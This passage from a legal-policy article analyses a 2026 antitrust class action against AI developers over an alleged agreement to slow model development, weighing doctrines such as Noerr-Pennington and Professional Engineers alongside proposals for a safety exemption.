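| 15 September | Lehane says OpenAI has been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Confirmation |

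An offer is easier to identify in these statements than an acceptance. Amodei asked developers to agree on standards and limits, but none of the three men who endorsed his essay that day said which of its proposals his company was accepting. Hassabis said that the details still needed work, which sounds more like starting a negotiation than concluding one. Foley's dinner guests, by contrast, knew the specific commission he planned to charge, 7 percent.

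The plaintiffs also describe the terms more strongly than Altman did. He wrote that progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be", while they allege an agreement that it "should be slower than competition would otherwise produce". Only the plaintiffs' wording describes a restraint on competition. A company can go more slowly than it could, for example by spending longer on tests, without an agreement with anyone else.

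William Page's definition of a tacit agreement probably does not help the plaintiffs much. The definition does not require an exchange of promises, and the four leaders did tell one another their intentions, at least vaguely. But legislators and the public also had good reason to want to hear those intentions, and by 18 September no company had visibly slowed down as a result. The passengers who sued over seat capacity, by contrast, could point to hundreds of statements and more than six years of conduct.

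The private talks between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind may therefore matter more than the public statements. Discovery could show whether the companies discussed training schedules or only how to contain AI agents. Hetzscholdt (2026) published ChatGPT-5.6's analysis of the complaint on his blog, *Pascal's Substack*. ChatGPT-5.6 is an OpenAI product. According to its analysis, the plaintiffs also allege that a working group had existed since July. The analysis concludes that the plaintiffs have a respectable argument for discovery but have not proved an illegal agreement.

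That seems right for the three companies that were talking. The case against SpaceXAI is weaker, because Lehane did not name it and Musk's reply did not commit the company to anything.

### The request for a waiver

Amodei had written that the government did not need to join the developers' discussions but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The plaintiffs answer that Congress has enacted no exemption and no agency has required the companies to slow down. They argue that the companies raised the legal question only because they understood their plans as coordination, and that going ahead without a waiver shows intent.

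The first inference is weak. A company may ask for a waiver because it plans to do something illegal, or because it plans to do something lawful that its lawyers are unsure about. If courts treated such a request as a sign of guilt, companies would have a reason not to ask. However, Amodei's request suggests that he expected some of the conversations to go beyond ordinary technical advice.

Altman's remark is also ambiguous. Huamani quotes him as welcoming a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, then saying that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption or legislation "to begin the work of providing this confidence". He may have meant that this particular work was already lawful, but the plaintiffs take him to mean that OpenAI would coordinate regardless of the law. In a civil case, they do not have to prove that the companies knew they were breaking the law, so the waiver request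 helps them mainly by making an agreement more believable.

### Slower improvement as a limit on output

Agreements between competitors to limit output are usually illegal *per se*, like price fixing. In his June article, written before the lawsuit, Felstead argued that a coordinated pause could fall into this category because it is formally an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

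The *Buist* plaintiffs claim that the companies agreed to improve the product more slowly, rather than to sell fewer subscriptions. Such an agreement is less obviously a limit on output. In the short run, a slowdown could even give subscribers more AI to use, since computers that are not training the next model can run the current one.

Competition authorities have acted against agreements to hold back technology before. In *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association* (1969), the Justice Department accused American car makers of conspiring not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they accepted a consent decree. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. These cases support the plaintiffs' view that companies compete through innovation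 as well as price. But pollution controls protect the public, whereas the AI developers say they want to hold back technology that might endanger it. Neither case produced an American judgment that such an agreement is illegal *per se*.

The answer probably depends on what the developers agreed to do. If they only exchanged advice about dangerous behaviour in their models, they restrained very little. A common safeguard could delay some releases, but only as a side effect. A limit on the rate of progress would restrain competition directly and be the hardest to defend.

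If a court used the rule of reason instead, the plaintiffs would have to define a market and show that the agreement harmed competition in it. They might struggle, because Meta and the Chinese developers of open-weight models are not defendants and remain free to improve their products. If subscribers can easily switch to those models, the slowdown will harm them less, but it will also do less for safety.

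### What subscribers may have lost

To recover damages, the plaintiffs must show that the agreement injured them financially. Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month and slower development makes it worth 5 percent less than it would otherwise have been. The subscriber loses $1 a month, which comes to 20 cents over the six days between the statements and the lawsuit, or 60 cents after trebling.

Across 20 million subscribers, the same loss would come to $240 million over a year, or $720 million after trebling. Each member of an illegal conspiracy is liable for the full amount, so SpaceXAI could in principle have to pay all of it. The lawsuit is therefore a serious threat even though no single subscriber has lost much.

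The 5 percent will be hard to prove because the plaintiffs would need to show how good the models would have been without the agreement. They also sued before any company had delayed a product in response to Amodei's essay. The more capable models that Anthropic and OpenAI released in November will not help them.

Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks gives the plaintiffs a more definite harm to claim. If that model would have made a subscription worth $5 more each month, a six-week delay costs each subscriber about $7. But the plaintiffs would have to show that Anthropic delayed because of an agreement. Amodei presented the delay as the company's own choice, and the plaintiffs have said they do not object to such choices.

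For an injunction, the plaintiffs need to show only that they are likely to suffer a loss. A judge could order the companies not to agree on the pace of development, but could hardly order them to train models faster. The companies might then keep slowing down separately, each expecting the others to do the same.

### Lobbying and the limits of its protection

The developers can argue that much of what they said was lobbying. Under the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine, companies do not violate antitrust law by jointly asking the government for rules that would restrict competition. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railroads had campaigned for laws that would hurt the trucking industry. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act did not cover such campaigns, even if the railroads wanted to harm their competitors. *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965)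 applied the same rule to lobbying executive officials.

This should protect Amodei's appeals for legislation and *Pacing the Frontier*, whose signatories asked the government to help develop ways to slow down. The plaintiffs accept that the companies may seek regulation.

The doctrine does not protect a private restraint that companies adopt while waiting for a law or to pressure the government. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington had agreed to take no new cases until the city raised their fees. They wanted legislation, but the Supreme Court still held their boycott illegal *per se*. If AI developers agreed to slow down until Congress acted, their aim of getting legislation would not protect the agreement either.

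A protected statement can also serve as evidence. In *Pennington*, the Supreme Court said that a judge may admit evidence of lobbying to show the purpose and character of other conduct. Even if Amodei's request for a waiver was lawful, it could therefore help the plaintiffs explain what the private talks were for, so *Noerr-Pennington* probably narrows the case without ending it.

### Safety as a defence after Professional Engineers

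Under the rule of reason, the developers could try to justify an agreement by its benefits. Their main obstacle would be *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's ethics code prohibited engineers from bidding against one another on price, which the society argued would lead to poor work and endanger the public. As Felstead recounts, the Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

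Suppose a slowdown costs subscribers $1 billion but reduces the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one percentage point. The expected benefit is $10 billion, ten times the cost. After *Professional Engineers*, a court might still refuse to count that benefit, because it comes from less competition and goes mostly to people who don't buy subscriptions. The judge could accept that the danger is real but say that only Congress can decide to limit competition because of it.

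Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on outsiders. This hope is reasonable, but it doesn't clearly distinguish AI developers from engineers, since a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer. The developers would mainly be arguing that their risk is much larger.

The defendants have a better argument for common safety standards. Subscribers want a model that will not leak their data or misuse their accounts, and a shared test lets them compare products. That is a benefit to competition, which *Professional Engineers* allows a court to consider. An agreement to pause after a specific test failure would also be easier to defend than an agreement to go slower in general, since the engineers in that case had banned competitive bids on simple and complicated projects alike.

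### Would a published framework be safer?

Felstead discusses a detailed plan by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett for coordinated pauses. A developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities would pause work on it and notify the others, who would pause work on similar models. Work would resume once the developers had dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on how they commit to this:

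| Arrangement | Felstead's view of the risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself whether to pause | Little concern, because there is no agreement |
| Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who triggers pauses | More defensible, but one company's failed test still stops another's work |
| The developers formally agree to pause together | Could be illegal *per se* |

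A safety framework belongs in the first row if a developer would follow it whatever its rivals did. OpenAI, for example, promises to halt development at its Critical threshold because of the danger posed by its own model. It can also point to independent reasons for publishing the framework, including California's disclosure law. The plaintiffs' case in *Buist* would be much weaker if it relied only on such documents.

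Competitor clauses make this defence harder because they make the developer's conduct depend on what rivals do. The law firm Cravath (2026) described Anthropic's policy as a set of "public but non-binding" commitments, so a rival that relies on it has no enforceable promise. That is not a complete answer, since Foley's guests had no enforceable promise either. If several developers adopted matching clauses and then slowed down together, plaintiffs could use the same theory that the government used against General Electric and Westinghouse. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might challenge even a clause that nobody matched as an invitation to collude.

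In its charter, an older statement of principles, OpenAI makes a more unusual promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. In an earlier article, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) points out that OpenAI could stop competing on its own but would presumably need the other project's consent to assist it. Carrying out the promise might therefore require an illegal agreement. He doubts this will ever happen, because OpenAI has not defined when the promise applies.

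The September exchange is legally riskier than an ordinary framework because Amodei asked rivals to act together and they replied. It is also vaguer than most frameworks, which makes an agreement harder to prove. If the developers now add the missing terms, they will make the slowdown more effective and the plaintiffs' case stronger. Felstead makes the same point about any pause, since the commitments, notices, checks and penalties that make it work are also evidence of an agreement.

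### How much the law discourages useful cooperation

Felstead argues that legal uncertainty alone can stop companies from cooperating, even when they would eventually win in court. Such cooperation could include exchanging reports of dangerous incidents, testing each other's models and sharing computing power for safety research. Anthropic has said that clearer antitrust rules would help determine whether and how developers can work together on safety standards.

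There is little direct evidence of this effect. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models already released. Felstead suggests that fear of antitrust scrutiny may have been the reason, but each company also had an obvious interest in keeping its unreleased models secret. Three developers later held talks for several weeks without an exemption, so the law had not stopped all cooperation.

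On the other hand, *Buist* shows that the fear has some basis. The companies faced a class action within days of a few public endorsements, and they may have to pay for years of litigation even if they win. Lawyers at other companies will probably advise their executives to say less. The public may lose little if those companies stop discussing the pace of development but continue to share safety research, but there is a danger that they will stop doing both.

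### What officials have said about an exemption

Amodei asked for a narrow waiver, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The administration's term "moat-digging" implies that the companies want to protect themselves from competitors. Trump had already rejected their calls for regulation, asking why they would want rules that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He has called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy".

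FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits among themselves, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The two requests are compatible, because a company might want permission to coordinate until Congress passes a law. But once companies have that permission, they have less reason to keep asking for the law.

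The Justice Department's position is less clear. In December 2024, the department and the FTC withdrew their joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had described types of cooperation they were unlikely to challenge. Ferguson, then a commissioner, voted against the withdrawal. The agencies have since opened a public inquiry into new guidance, and several respondents asked them to protect safety work by AI developers.

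Some senators have been more receptive. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the year, an effort linked to Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat. The exemption had not become law when the *Buist* plaintiffs sued. But Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would agree to exempt such powerful companies.

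### The main proposals

An informal promise from the White House would not be enough to protect the developers. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies would have gained no immunity even if federal officials had known about their scheme to raise prices and tacitly approved it. Congress can grant an exemption, but an agency can usually say only that it does not plan to sue, which leaves subscribers and state governments free to sue.

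Felstead suggests two models for legislation. One is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats. The other is the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which applies the rule of reason to joint research and can limit damages to the actual loss. That Act excludes agreements to restrict output, so Congress would have to amend it to cover a pause. Felstead would restrict the change to specific safety triggers, with a time limit and outside review.

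Companies can also ask the Justice Department whether it intends to challenge a particular plan, and the department answers in a business review letter. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) preferred this kind of guidance to an exemption. One wanted the agencies to respond promptly, to reassure companies and set limits. Another warned that a law could become obsolete as the technology changes, while an agency can more easily amend its guidance. The Chamber is a business lobby and published only a handful of anonymous answers, but the experts' reluctance to support an exemption is notable because many businesses would benefit from weaker antitrust rules.

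One expert thought a standards organisation could handle safety under existing law. Such an organisation would suit shared tests and safeguards, but it would not automatically have the protection from antitrust law that lobbying receives. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit packed a private standards body's meeting with their supporters to keep plastic conduit out of its code. The Supreme Court refused to treat this as lobbying, even though many governments routinely adopted the code.

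Another expert preferred regulation, believing the developers had already shown that they lacked the incentive to protect the public. Felstead also thinks the cleanest solution is a legal duty to stop at specified thresholds, since companies that obey the same law are not conspiring. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that in September, Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) describes another proposal, which would require certain AI companies to disclose more and have the FTC enforce the requirement. Disclosure could let developers check on one another without a private arrangement to exchange information, though it would not limit how fast they develop AI.

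| Proposal | What it would do | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption | Block lawsuits over the conduct it covers | Which conduct to cover |
| Amended research law | Rule of reason and lower damages for safety pauses | Lawsuits by subscribers |
| Business review letter | Show whether the Justice Department plans to sue | Lawsuits by subscribers and states |
| Standards body | Produce common tests and safeguards | Any limit on the rate of progress |
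| Regulation | Require every covered developer to meet the same rules | Whether Congress will act |

### The risk of sheltering a cartel

An exemption could be profitable for developers even if it made nobody safer. Suppose four companies each spend $20 billion a year on training, mostly to avoid losing customers to one another. If all four cut that spending by a quarter, each saves $5 billion a year and none falls behind the others. They would have reason to want this agreement even without a safety problem, and an outsider could not easily tell whether safety or savings was the stronger motive.

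One of the Chamber of Commerce's experts noted that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards and justifying them on safety grounds. Large developers could also write standards that smaller ones cannot afford to meet. Felstead agrees that any exemption needs conditions to prevent ordinary collusion, and opposes a general exemption.

A narrow exemption for safety information would carry less risk, but companies can probably defend most such exchanges already. It also would not cover the pace of development, which Amodei most wanted to coordinate. An exemption that did would have to let competitors restrict their output, so someone other than the developers should decide when a restriction is necessary and when it ends. That exemption would start to resemble regulation, and Congress might do better to write the limits itself. For incident reports and shared testing,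 guidance from the agencies would be a sensible first step, since they could publish it without Congress.
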